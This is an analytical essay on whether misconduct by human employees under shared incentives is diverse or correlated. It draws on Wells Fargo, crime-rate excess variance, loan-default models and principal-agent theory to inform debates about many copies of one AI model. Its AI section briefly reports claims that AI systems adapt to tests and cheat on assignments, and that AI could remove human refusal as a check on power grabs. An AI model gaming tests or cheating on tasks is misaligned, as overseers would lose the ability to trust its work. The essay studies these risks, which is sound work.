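# Correlated misconduct among human employees under shared incentives

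## The claim that human misconduct is diverse and limits itself

Misconduct is correlated when one employee's offending makes it more likely, for whatever reason, that a colleague is offending too. A well-known case is Wells Fargo, a large American bank, which dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years for opening accounts or ordering services that customers had not asked for. Yet people often claim that employees misbehave in different ways, with one padding an expense claim and another leaving early on Fridays, and that these faults never add up to much. This claim has become important in debates about artificial intelligence, where people use it to suggest that human staff are less worrying than many copies of one AI model. Unless Wells Fargo was an extreme exception, some part of the claim is wrong, and it is important to identify which part.

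Misconduct is conduct by an employee at work that breaks the law or the employer's stated rules, whether or not the employer gains from it. A shared incentive is a reward, target or threat that many employees face in the same form, such as a weekly sales quota. Misconduct is parallel when many people commit the same kind of offense without an agreement or an order, and coordinated when people offend together by agreement or on instruction. Both can leave the same evidence, such as an identical false entry in a thousand files. But a coordinated scheme depends on its members staying loyal to one another, while people in parallel misconduct act independently, so one person's refusal removes only that person's share.

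### The claim in four premises

The diversity claim is the claim that employees' departures from their employers' interests are diverse and therefore self-limiting. Misconduct is self-limiting if it shrinks or stops through forces it sets off itself, without action from outside the organisation. In its strongest form the claim rests on four premises:

1. Employees' departures from their employer's interests point in different directions.
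2. The departures arise independently, so that one employee's going astray does not make a colleague's more likely.
3. The sum of the departures therefore stays small.
4. Colleagues who do not share a given departure get in its way.

There is some reason to believe each of these. Employees want different things, and their jobs give them different opportunities to misbehave. An accountant, unlike a driver, can falsify an invoice. Some departures from what the employer wants offset each other, as when an overcautious credit officer rejects a loan that an overeager salesman has promised. It is plausible that employees misbehave independently, because people usually break rules in secret. Someone who falsifies expenses has good reason to hide it from colleagues, and colleagues who don't know about it cannot copy it.

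The conclusion that misconduct adds up to little harm is supposed to follow from the first two premises. Everyday observation supports it less than it seems to. Companies with a hundred thousand employees still function even though employees misread instructions, privately disagree with them, and behave better on probation than afterwards. But firms that failed because of their employees' misconduct are no longer there to be counted, and a profitable firm can absorb a large, steady loss for decades without anyone noticing.

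Resistance from colleagues does not require much virtue. A worker who would have to cover for an absent coworker has a selfish reason to object, and so does a rival for the same promotion.

The first two premises are easy to confuse. Employees can depart from their employer's interests independently and still all in one direction, since most people would like more pay for less effort. If ten thousand employees each decide on their own to leave half an hour early, the employer loses five thousand hours a day. A single cause can also push employees in different directions. A rumour of layoffs may lead one to copy the client list and another to stop trying. The argument needs both premises because, roughly, differences in direction keep the total effect small on average, and independence keeps it from changing suddenly.

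The premise about colleagues is also incomplete. A diverse workforce includes people who lack the offender's motive, but they may not notice the offence, object to it or have the standing to stop it. A colleague with something different to hide may well prefer that people not look into each other's conduct.

The claim concerns departures from the employer's interests, but dismissals and prosecutions record misconduct, which is not always the same thing. A department head who spends the rest of the budget in December to keep next year's from shrinking costs the employer money but may break no rule. An engineer who rigs a safety test breaks the law but may make the employer richer until someone finds out. Evidence about misconduct therefore tests the claim most directly when the offence also hurts the employer. When the employer profits, the fourth premise is weaker than usual, because the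 managers best placed to stop the offence have the least reason to do so.

### Where the claim enters debates about AI

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has compared using AI systems in safety research to hiring. An employer wants the most competent people available and accepts some risk that a new hire will be disruptive, or will produce work that looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. Shah thinks these risks are more severe with AI but sees no reason to approach them differently.

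A critic altered the comparison by imagining that the employer gets ten thousand copies of the new hire, all thinking fifty times faster than everyone else. In this version, the employer is a growing nonprofit that puts some of the copies in its personnel department. If the copies are bad hires, the critic argued, they will recruit more like themselves and change the culture until the founders lose control of the organisation.

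Shah replied that the head of Google is already in a similar position, and that the critic had greatly overrated the typical employee. Shah said that people also fail staged tests of ethics, citing the Milgram experiment, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. People prepare for job interviews, much as models may adapt to tests. They mislead their managers, and many brag about it to each other. Senior staff flatter their superiors, and Shah thought that if junior staff do so less, it is because someone would notice. Shah was unsure how often employees knowingly cheat on their assignments, but thought that AI systems probably do it more, partly because humans take care not to get caught. The critic answered that things are not fine with human staff, since growing nonprofits drift away from their missions more or less by default.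 Shah agreed that this drift happens but did not regard it as a massive risk.

The two sides were largely answering different questions. Shah's list concerns how often an employee departs from what the employer wants, while the remark about ten thousand copies concerns whether those departures happen at the same time. If every employee misleads a manager one time in fifty, the average is the same whether the lies are spread over the year or all told on one morning. The copies are a special worry only if ten thousand separate people would not all be wrong together. The comparison relies on this diversity claim without stating it.

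In the reply, Shah neither defends nor attacks the claim, but does mention employees who brag about fooling their managers. Their colleagues know and do nothing, which is poor support for the fourth premise. Another participant, who was arguing that AI systems are in some ways more trustworthy than people, mentioned two failings that everybody expects of humans: working for the promotion, and spending the department's money so as not to lose it. These examples count against the first premise, because everyone under the same promotion system and budget rule has the same reason to go wrong in the same way.

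Other writers assert parts of the claim, sometimes for different purposes. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, comes closest to stating the first premise, and counts the differences among workers as a cost. Dai argues that companies stop growing at a certain size because the costs of coordinating people grow faster than the number of people. Much of the cost comes from differences in values, including the expense of monitoring staff and the losses when employees pursue their own ends instead of the employer's. On Dai's account, a company staffed entirely by AI systems aligned with its chief executive would avoid almost all of this cost. Shah summarised the argument in the same terms in a comment on Dai's post.

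Dai does not present these differences as a safeguard, but friction that slows honest cooperation ought to slow a conspiracy as well. Dai's account, if right, therefore gives some reason to accept the diversity claim for coordinated misconduct, but not for parallel misconduct, which needs no cooperation. One item on Dai's list, the bad Nash equilibrium, even counts against the claim. In such an equilibrium, everyone would be better off if all behaved differently, but nobody gains by changing course alone. People with very different goals can settle into one and all do the same thing, such as inflating their sales figures because everyone else's are inflated.

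The clearest advocates of the fourth premise write mainly about political power. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, says that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that this need "acts as a natural check". Its examples of refusal include an employee who will not break antitrust law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes a similar point about officials and soldiers who refuse or delay plainly unlawful orders. It cites South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse. Both documents warn that AI systems could remove this check by doing these people's work.

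These are good examples of resistance, but in each, somebody at the top needs the cooperation of people further down, and enough refusals will defeat the plan. A bank clerk who declines to open a false account doesn't stop clerks at other branches from opening them. Anthropic also limits the check to "clearly illegitimate actions". A soldier told to act against a parliament can see what is being asked, but a clerk who ticks a box on a customer's behalf may not think of it as fraud, particularly if the branch manager calls it good service.

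Anthropic's document also compares Claude with employees when explaining why Claude should be slow to act alone on evidence of fraud. A human who found the same evidence would often know more of the background, whereas Claude often cannot take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues, and its errors may recur across many conversations. This is a fair point in favour of human staff, but a trusted colleague may either talk someone out of a fraud or explain how the other staff commit it.

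Claims about AI are more explicit. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a million copies of each of a few models would amount to "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Evan Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that whether the first advanced AI is aligned will probably be highly correlated with whether later ones are. These claims distinguish AI from employees only to the extent that employees' conduct is less correlated.

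People assume the diversity claim more often than they argue for it, and its defenders tend to argue for one premise at a time. A weaker version holds only that employees are more diverse than copies of a model. Wells Fargo is a serious problem for the strong version but leaves the weaker one open, since 5,300 offenders in a workforce many times that size may still be more varied than 5,300 copies of one model.

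### What would count as evidence

Misconduct can become correlated in four ways. The first is a common cause, an outside condition such as a sales target that influences many people at once. The second is contagion, in which misconduct spreads from person to person through example, teaching or changed norms. The third is selection, in which hiring, promotion, dismissal and resignation change who works in an organisation. Selection produces correlation when the people who remain are alike in their readiness to offend. The fourth is copying, in which a product, program or procedure repeats one decision many times without a new choice each time.

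Common causes, contagion, selection and copying threaten different parts of the argument. A common cause can lead employees to misbehave in similar ways even if they never speak to one another. Contagion makes one employee's misconduct depend on another's. Selection can have both effects and can also remove the people who would object, as in the critic's story about the personnel department. Copying makes the diversity of the workforce largely irrelevant, because a handful of people decide and thousands of others may build or sell the result without knowing there was anything to object to.

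Sorting an organisation's known offences by kind would test the first premise, that human misconduct is diverse. A wide variety of offences would support it, whereas a concentration in one offence would count against it, especially if the pay scheme rewards that offence. However, a concentration of false accounts may reflect the employer's decision to search its records for them. It is stronger evidence if another employer, which did not set its staff the same target, searched as hard and found fewer.

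Offences are not independent if they cluster in time or place more than they would by chance, but clustering alone does not identify the cause. If misconduct rises in the same month at branches that have no contact with each other, just after a target changed, a common cause is likely. If it rises in one team after a known offender joins, contagion is more likely, although managers may have sent the offender to a team that was already lax. The best evidence for independence would be offences that remained scattered under a strong shared incentive.

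The total amount of misconduct is the hardest thing to establish, because most of it is hidden. Scandals show that the total sometimes grows very large, but not how often, since they come to light partly because they are large. Random audits would be a much better guide, ideally in organisations of different sizes to show whether losses grow more slowly than the number of staff.

Support for the fourth premise depends on who stopped the misconduct and how long it had run. A decline after colleagues complained would support the premise. Evidence that the employer dismissed the people who complained, or that the misconduct went on for years until a regulator or a journalist intervened, would count heavily against it. However, the record is probably biased against the premise, because misconduct that ends when a colleague objects usually leaves nothing to record.

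## How correlation changes the total, and how it is measured

The third premise of the diversity claim is that the sum of employees' departures stays small. This depends partly on arithmetic, and probability theory provides a way to calculate how much independence contributes.

Suppose that an organisation has N employees and that each offends in a given year with probability p. The expected number of offenders is Np, whether or not the employees influence each other. Correlation changes only how far the actual number is likely to stray from that average. Score each employee 1 for offending and 0 for not offending, and let r be the correlation between any two employees' scores. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give a formula equivalent to this one for the variance of the number of offenders:

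Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. Each of the N employees contributes a variance of p(1 − p), plus a covariance of r times p(1 − p) with each of the N − 1 others. In a large organisation there are far more pairs than employees, so even a very weak correlation between any two employees can add more to the total variance than the individual variances do.

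If each of 100,000 employees has a 1% probability of misconduct, the expected number of offenders is 1,000. If the correlation between any two employees, r, is zero, the standard deviation is about 31, and the number of offenders will almost always lie between 900 and 1,100. If r is 0.01, the expected number is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 995, almost as large as the expected number itself.

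A correlation (r) of 0.01 makes little difference between two people. If one employee is offending, the chance that a given colleague is also offending rises from 1% to about 2%, which no manager could detect by watching the pair. If employees offend independently, the standard deviation of the number of offenders, as a share of the workforce, shrinks as the organisation grows, but with r at 0.01 it never falls below about one percentage point, however large the organisation. If r is 1, everybody offends in one year out of a hundred and nobody does in the others. People who worry about copies of one AI model have something close to this in mind.

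The formula also works with the average correlation over all pairs of employees, so how many people an influence reaches matters more than how strongly it affects them. Suppose the 100,000 employees work in independent teams of ten, and in each team either everyone offends or no one does. The standard deviation is then only about 100, a tenth of what a faint influence on the whole company produces.

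### Errors that cancel and harms that add up

Independence also lets individual faults cancel out, but only if they can have opposite signs. Suppose each of the 100,000 employees misprices a contract by $100, with an even chance of going too high or too low. If they erred independently, the total error would typically be about $32,000, compared with $10 million if they all erred the same way. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors would raise the typical total to about $1 million.

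One employee's honesty does not undo a colleague's forged accounts, so a thousand forgers do the same damage whether or not they have ever met. Independence makes the number of forgers predictable, which helps an employer budget for the losses, but does not reduce it. For harms of this kind, the third premise holds only if the probability of offending is low, and a diverse workforce does not guarantee that.

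Correlation can still make such harms worse when the damage grows faster than the number of offenders. A bank may be able to compensate the victims of a thousand forgers but lose its licence if there are eight thousand in a single year. If damage rose with the square of the number of offenders, a correlation of 0.01 would roughly double the expected damage in the example above. On the other hand, a sudden increase in offences is easier to notice than a steady trickle.

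### A common shock and many quiet years

The variance does not show what a typical year looks like. That requires a model of where the correlation comes from, and banks have long used one for loans, which also tend to default together. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) sets out a version in which a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. The value of the assets depends partly on a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck.

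The model carries over to employees if reluctance to offend takes the place of the borrower's assets. Employee i has a reluctance of

Xᵢ = √ρ · Y + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

where Y is the same for everyone and Zᵢ is personal to the employee. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The employee offends if Xᵢ falls below a threshold, which is about −2.33 when the probability of offending is 1%. A harsh sales target is a low value of Y, which brings everyone closer to the threshold at once. The latent correlation ρ measures how much of an employee's reluctance is shared with colleagues.

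Once Y is known, each employee offends independently with probability

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a very large workforce the share of offenders will be almost exactly this probability, because the personal parts average out. The common factor does not average out, so it alone decides whether the year is good or bad.

Setting Y to zero in the formula that Vasicek (1991) derived for loans, in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution*, gives the median share. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.2, the median is about 0.5%, the 90th percentile about 2.5% and the 99th about 7.5%. An organisation of 100,000 would have fewer than 500 offenders in half of all years, and about 7,500 or more in one year out of a hundred. If employees were independent, the one-in-a-hundred year would bring about 1,070. With the correlation, the share is below its long-run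 average of 1% in roughly 71% of years.

The latent correlation of 0.2 describes people's hidden reluctance, so it is not comparable with the r of 0.01 used earlier. Because most changes in reluctance never move anyone across the threshold, it produces a correlation of only about 0.024 between the yes-or-no outcomes here.

Years with little misconduct are therefore poor evidence of safety. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, considers a bank that has seen one default among 1,000 borrowers. If defaults are independent and the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing one default or none is 0.05%, so the bank can safely conclude that the rate is lower. With a latent correlation of 0.2, that chance is about 26%, so the bank can conclude very little. The same applies to an employer who finds one offender among 1,000 staff. Correlation also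 makes the everyday observation that companies mostly function weaker evidence of safety. If years were independent, an organisation in this model would have about a 74% chance of going thirty years without 7.5% of its staff offending in any one year.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real workforce. The value of 0.2 is assumed, and the size of the worst years depends on the assumption that the common factor follows a bell curve. Vasicek found that the formula fitted the tail of a simulated loss distribution for a real bank's 479 loans fairly well, but loans are quite different from sales staff. Managers also choose a sales target, unlike the state of the economy, and may keep it for a decade, in which case bad years would come in a row.

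### Independent under one incentive, correlated across many

In the one-factor model, employees never communicate, and each decides alone given the common factor. Their decisions can still be correlated because the factor affects all of them, so showing that employees didn't communicate doesn't establish the second premise, independence.

Suppose two banks each employ 100,000 clerks. A severe quota at the first gives every clerk a 5% chance of forging an account, while a mild quota at the second gives every clerk a 0.2% chance. Investigators will find about 5,000 forgers at the first bank and about 200 at the second, in both cases scattered over the branches as if at random, with no sign that any of them copied another. Each bank's investigator could truthfully report that the clerks there acted independently. But someone who learns that a clerk is a forger, without knowing which bank the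 clerk works for, should think it more likely that the clerk's colleagues are forgers too, because the clerk probably works at the first bank.

Whether misconduct counts as correlated thus depends on what one holds fixed. Even if the second premise is true inside every organisation in every year, the total can still vary, because the incentive differs between organisations and from year to year. To measure this kind of correlation, researchers have to compare many groups.

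### Excess variance in crime rates

The best-known way to measure this correlation comes from research on ordinary crime. In *Crime and Social Interactions*, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (1996) asked whether crime rates differ between places by more than independent choices would produce. If the residents of every city acted independently and had the same probability p of committing a crime, crime rates would still differ slightly between cities by chance. After an adjustment for population, the variance of those differences would be p(1 − p), so the ratio of the actual variance to this benchmark would be close to 1. In a sample of 70 places, the ratio would lie between 0.61 and 1.49 in 99% of cases.

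For serious crimes in 658 American cities in 1985, the ratio was about 1,314. It plays the same role as the bracket [1 + (N − 1)r] in the variance formula. The average city in the sample had about 129,000 residents, so the ratio corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.01 between two residents of the same city. The value in the worked example is therefore plausible, at least for crime.

Some of this excess arises because cities differ in poverty, schooling and policing. Glaeser and colleagues removed the variation they could predict from eleven such characteristics, then estimated how much of the remainder was due to differences they could not observe. They attributed the rest to people influencing each other.

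They interpreted the remaining ratio with a model in which a city's residents stand in a ring. Some always obey the law, some always break it, and everyone else imitates the neighbour on one side. When fewer people have fixed habits, the runs of neighbours who behave alike are longer. The average length of a run gives the size of the group that would account for the ratio.

| Crime (1985) | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment | Implied group size |
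|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 10 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Rape | 27 | 15 | 7 |
| Robbery | 409 | 155 | 78 |
| Assault | 269 | 224 | 112 |
| Burglary | 424 | 236 | 118 |
| Car theft | 651 | 382 | 191 |
| Larceny | 744 | 441 | 221 |

The ordering is plausible, since friends teach each other to steal, but few people murder because a neighbour did. As a check, Glaeser and colleagues applied the method to causes of death. The adjusted ratio was 1.0 for suicide and 2.3 for pneumonia and influenza, so the method does not indicate influence in every case.

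Glaeser and colleagues also checked the proportion of residents who are female, a trait people cannot acquire by imitating their neighbours. In the 1970 data, its adjusted ratio was 59, far higher than for murder or rape in 1985. They attribute this to migration, which is surely right. But if similar people moving to the same places can produce a ratio of 59, it can also produce some of the ratio for theft. In an organisation, the equivalent of migration is selection through hiring and resignation.

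Repeat offenders are a further problem, because police count crimes rather than criminals. One thief who steals ten times looks like ten people acting together. When Glaeser and colleagues assumed 6.4 crimes per criminal, a figure from a survey of prison inmates, the ratio for serious crime fell from 755 to 112. The correction also changes the ranking of crimes. Larceny, with more than ten offences per offender, drops to 39, below burglary, robbery and assault, while car theft remains high at 136. The finding that petty crime spreads most easily is therefore less secure than the finding that most crimes are correlated to some degree. The same problem arises when forged accounts are counted instead of the people who forged them.

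The adjusted ratios also depend heavily on how one treats unmeasured differences between cities. When Glaeser and colleagues used a city's 1985 crime rate to help predict its 1986 rate, the ratio for serious crime fell to 155. This may remove too much, because the 1985 rate already reflects whatever influence people had on each other. In an earlier version with the same title, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (1995) wrote that their results strongly suggested that geographic differences, observed or not, were not the explanation. In the published paper, they were more cautious and conceded that readers who reject their assumptions should take the ratios as measuring some mixture of influence and unmeasured differences, which seems the safest reading.

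### Financial misconduct in American cities

In *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2015) examined public companies headquartered in the twenty largest US metropolitan areas for patterns similar to those in street crime. They used a database of over 1,000 cases in which federal authorities brought charges for offences such as misstating earnings or insider trading. Because the unit of analysis is the company, the study concerns whether executives at different employers offend together, and it cannot show how similarly the staff of one employer behave.

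In a typical year, about one company in 190 engaged in misconduct in Indianapolis, Seattle and Minneapolis, compared with about one in 60 in Dallas, St. Louis and Miami. Misconduct also rose and fell within each city over time. When the rate among local companies in other industries was one percentage point higher, a company's odds of misconduct were about 8% higher.

Such figures count only detected misconduct, so a city may look corrupt because its investigators are diligent. Parsons and colleagues tested this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron. In 2002, Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had no reason to cover up frauds that Andersen had missed, so detection should have been high in every city. When cities were ranked by misconduct among Andersen's former clients, the ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with the ranking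 for other companies. This is useful evidence that conduct itself differs between cities, though the numbers are small, and six of the twenty cities recorded no misconduct among the former clients.

The published version of the study, Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2018), also titled *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, includes a formal test for excess variance. The test uses a model in which the underlying rate may differ between cities, and the evidence that it does is very strong. Parsons and colleagues then ranked the cities on five other kinds of misbehaviour, including political corruption, fraud by financial advisers and marital infidelity. Once they took this ranking into account, chance could explain the remaining differences. The result is striking, but it is imprecise because it rests on only twenty cities.

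It is harder to say why executives in the same city are alike. Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2014) argued in *Peer Effects and Corporate Corruption*, a summary of an early draft, that executives influence one another, partly because large companies followed only other large local companies and small ones only other small ones. Executives of similar companies are more likely to meet, but they are also more likely to have similar pay schemes and face the same kind of investor, so a common cause explains the pattern about as well.

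The 2015 working paper contains a better test. It uses four cities that are each dominated by one industry, such as Houston with energy. Parsons and colleagues used the misconduct rate of energy companies elsewhere in the country to predict the rate among Houston's energy companies, and found that misconduct at Houston's other companies followed the predicted rate. Since the prediction uses no information from Houston, a strict or lax local regulator cannot explain the result. But a slump in the oil price could both tempt energy companies everywhere to misstate their earnings and reduce sales at Houston's shops. A Houston retailer might then falsify its accounts because of its own falling sales, rather than because of misconduct at local energy companies.

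Discussing *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* at a conference, Reuter (2015) raised the general objection that it is difficult to tell whether one chief executive influences another or both respond to the same local incentives. Reuter judged the evidence for influence stronger than expected but "not bullet proof", and noted that the most convincing test covers only four cities. The paper's 2018 version no longer claims to identify where a city's norms come from. It allows for differences between the people who live there, the influence of local institutions such as churches, and peer effects.

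Reuter also pointed out that the year, the industry and the city together explain less than 1% of the variation in which companies offend. These factors are nearly useless for predicting whether a particular company will offend. They may still matter a great deal for the total, because the share of variation that a group explains is roughly the correlation r between two of its members. In the worked example, an r of 0.01 multiplied the standard deviation by thirty. The effect is much smaller for a city with about 130 public companies than for an employer with 100,000 staff.

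### Why excess variance cannot identify the cause

Better counts would not settle the dispute over cities, because contagion and a common cause can produce exactly the same counts.

Suppose that the employees of a firm decide one after another whether to offend, and that each knows what the earlier ones did. The first offends with probability p. If i of the first n employees have offended, the next one does so with probability

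[p(1 − r) + ir] / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If misconduct spreads only by contagion, with no common cause, and p and r are both 0.01, one offender raises the next employee's probability of misconduct from 1% to 1.99%, while one honest colleague lowers it to 0.99%.

In the second case, the employees ignore each other, but each firm has its own rate of offending, which depends on its incentives. If these rates follow a beta distribution across firms, the number of offenders has the same probability distribution as in the first case. This is the beta-binomial distribution, which Hisakado and colleagues derive both ways. The two cases therefore produce the same pattern of counts, so someone with perfect counts from a million firms could not tell which process had generated them.

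A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Hisakado and colleagues cite, shows that any correlation in an unlimited population of interchangeable people is equivalent to independent choices under a rate that varies. A common cause can therefore always produce the same patterns as contagion when people are treated as interchangeable in the data. Selection can produce the same patterns as both, since a firm that attracts dishonest people will also have its own higher rate.

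Real employees differ in which colleagues they sit near and when they joined. Glaeser and colleagues used another difference, the size of the group, to distinguish copying between neighbours from influences on a whole city. The variance ratio should be about the same in large and small cities if people copy only their neighbours, but it should grow with population if something affects the whole city. A similar test for employers could check whether the ratio rises with the number of staff, as it should under a company-wide sales target.

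This comparison assumes that unmeasured differences are about as large among big groups as among small ones. Glaeser and colleagues found some sign that the differences were smaller among the largest cities, although leaving those cities out changed little. The assumption is more doubtful for companies, because large employers tend to manage by numerical targets and small ones often do not. The comparison also fails to isolate contagion that spreads through a whole company, as when everybody hears that the top sellers cheat. Researchers who estimate how far misconduct spreads between colleagues have therefore mostly stopped using counts and instead observe what individuals do when their co-workers change.

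## How one target moves different people in the same direction

Economists can also model one common cause, the shared incentive, without relying on counts of offences. Their models are mostly relevant to the first premise of the diversity claim, that employees depart from their employer's interests in different directions. They are less useful than experiments and workplace records for predicting how many employees will break rules to meet a target.

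### Paying for one task out of several

Most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that paying a bonus in such jobs can be worse than paying none. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, to make time for what the tests cover.

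In the model, an employee divides attention between two tasks, and the burden of working depends only on the total attention given. An employee who wants more pay will shift attention to whichever task earns more for an extra hour, and will keep working on both only if an extra hour earns the same on each. If the employer cannot measure one of the tasks at all, an extra hour on it earns nothing, so the employee will neglect it entirely unless the bonus for the other task is also zero.

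Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects both. They assume that people don't mind working up to a certain number of hours, so a contractor on a fixed fee will work those hours and divide them as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes the contractor attend only to speed. A fixed fee is therefore the best contract, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk. Economists had usually given workers' dislike of such risk as the reason for limiting bonuses.

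The result is extreme because the model's assumptions are extreme. Tasks can also help each other, and a bonus for arithmetic scores is more worthwhile if teaching arithmetic makes it easier to teach reasoning. But the model explains why people with little else in common neglect the same things under the same bonus, since it assumes nothing about the contractor's character except a preference for more money over less.

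Neglecting an unmeasured task usually breaks no rule, but Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a case of cheating. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina gave her geography pupils answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve her own performance rating. Passing on answers is harmful and still raises the measure, so it differs from dividing attention badly between two useful tasks.

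### Why everyone moves along the same line

The economist George Baker analysed a model that allows for harmful tasks, and Gibbons (2001) sets out a simple version in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. An employee puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into another, and the vector a stands for both. The vector f lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and g lists how much that unit raises the measure. The employee's contribution is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measured performance is g·a. Luck affects both, but it can be left out if the employee does not mind risk.

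No contract can depend on the contribution itself, so the employer pays a salary s plus a bonus of b for each unit of the measure. Effort costs the employee |a|²/2, or half of a₁² + a₂², so each additional unit is harder than the last. The employee chooses a to maximise

s + b(g·a) − |a|²/2

A little more effort on the first task brings in bg₁ per unit and costs a₁ per unit. The employee therefore stops at a₁ = bg₁, and for the same reason at a₂ = bg₂. Together these give

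a = bg

The vector f does not appear in this solution, so the work's value to the employer affects the employee's choices only if the employer has built that value into the measure or the bonus rate.

The surplus that employer and employee share is the contribution minus the cost of effort. Pay cancels out, because one side receives what the other gives up. Putting a = bg into f·a − |a|²/2 gives

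b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

which is highest when

b = (f·g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the two vectors point almost the same way, a strong bonus is worth paying. If they are nearly at right angles, the best bonus is close to zero.

Suppose a salesperson can either find customers products they will use or push products on them that they don't want. Each kind of sale adds one to the sales count, so g = (1, 1). A useful sale is worth 1 to the employer and an unwanted one costs it 0.5 in complaints and cancellations, so f = (1, −0.5).

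| Bonus rate b | Effort on each task | Contribution | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best rate is 0.25, and any rate above 0.5 leaves the two sides worse off together than if the salesperson did nothing. An employer who could dictate the salesperson's actions would get a surplus of 0.625, ten times what the best bonus achieves. The sales count rises steadily with b, so a manager who watched only the count would think the higher rates were working.

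According to Gibbons, Baker used the model to show that a measure is good if paying for it leads to useful actions, not, as people tend to think, if it is highly correlated with what the employer wants. For example, a bank's most profitable branches might have the most accounts per customer. Paying employees to open accounts wouldn't necessarily make other branches profitable, because the pattern arose when nobody had a reason to open useless ones.

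### How differences between employees enter

So far there has been only one employee. Suppose that employee i finds effort harder or easier than others, so that it costs kᵢ|a|²/2. The solution becomes

aᵢ = (b/kᵢ)g

At b = 1, people with k equal to 0.5, 1 and 2 put efforts of (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) into the two tasks. The first does four times as much as the third, but all three make one unwanted sale for every useful one. Differences in k change how far people move along g, but not their direction.

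A defender of the diversity claim could reply that people differ in more than energy. One salesperson enjoys helping pensioners, another likes the thrill of a hard sell, and these preferences have nothing to do with the bonus. The model can include them by giving each employee a vector of personal inclinations vᵢ, which adds vᵢ·a to the employee's satisfaction. If effort costs everyone the same again, the solution is

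aᵢ = bg + vᵢ

A negative amount of the second task now means talking customers out of things they don't need, which some employees will do. Suppose there are 10,000 employees at the best bonus rate of 0.25, and their inclinations are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for each task. Each employee's inclinations are typically about four times as strong as the bonus, so an observer watching one employee would mostly see that person's own habits. But across the whole workforce, the inclinations add up to only about 100 units on each task in one direction or the other, while the bonus adds 2,500. The diversity claim is therefore right about the part of conduct that comes from vᵢ but not the part that comes from bg.

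Employees may find different tasks difficult or unpleasant, and someone who hates pressing unwanted products on customers will do less of it than of honest selling, so the response to a bonus need not lie exactly along g. In this model, however, the bonus still leads everyone to do more of both tasks. An employer could hire people whose inclinations counter the fault in the measure, but their inclinations would then no longer be diverse.

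Different measures produce different faults. Gibbons quotes three American cases. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce a steady rise. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, paid commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. Customers accused its salespeople of overstating past usage to sell larger subscriptions. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs, and they misled customers into authorising unnecessary work. These employees look diverse as a group, but those within each company did what its measure rewarded. But economists picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so we cannot tell from them how often bonuses have such effects.

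### Conscience as a threshold

In Baker's model people shade their effort by degrees and have no scruples. Forging a signature is more like a yes-or-no decision, and many people would not do it for any bonus on offer. The usual starting point for modelling such decisions is Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, an economic analysis of law enforcement in which the main instruments are the probability of catching offenders and the size of their punishment. A simple way to add conscience is to give each person a moral cost, the smallest net gain for which that person would cheat. An employee then cheats if

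gain − expected penalty > moral cost

Suppose the net gain needed to overcome an employee's moral reluctance to cheat is spread evenly across a workforce from $0 to $1,000. The expected penalty is $50, such as a 1% chance of losing $5,000. If cheating brings in $250, the net gain is $200 and 20% of employees cheat. If it brings in $800, the net gain is $750 and 75% cheat. Each additional $10 of gain leads another 1% of the workforce to cheat.

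These employees range in character from people who would cheat for almost nothing to people who would do so only for nearly $1,000. These differences affect how many of them cheat at a given gain, but not the direction in which they cheat. Everyone who cheats inflates the figure that the employer pays for, so the harms add up, as they do with forged accounts.

Diversity makes the response smoother. If every employee had a moral cost of exactly $500, nobody would cheat for $250 and everybody would for $800. In a varied workforce, the share who cheat rises from 20% at $250 to 75% at $800. A varied workforce is therefore less likely to fail suddenly and completely than a uniform one, but it has some offenders at $250, when the uniform one has none. Whether an employer should want variety depends on how strong the temptation is likely to be.

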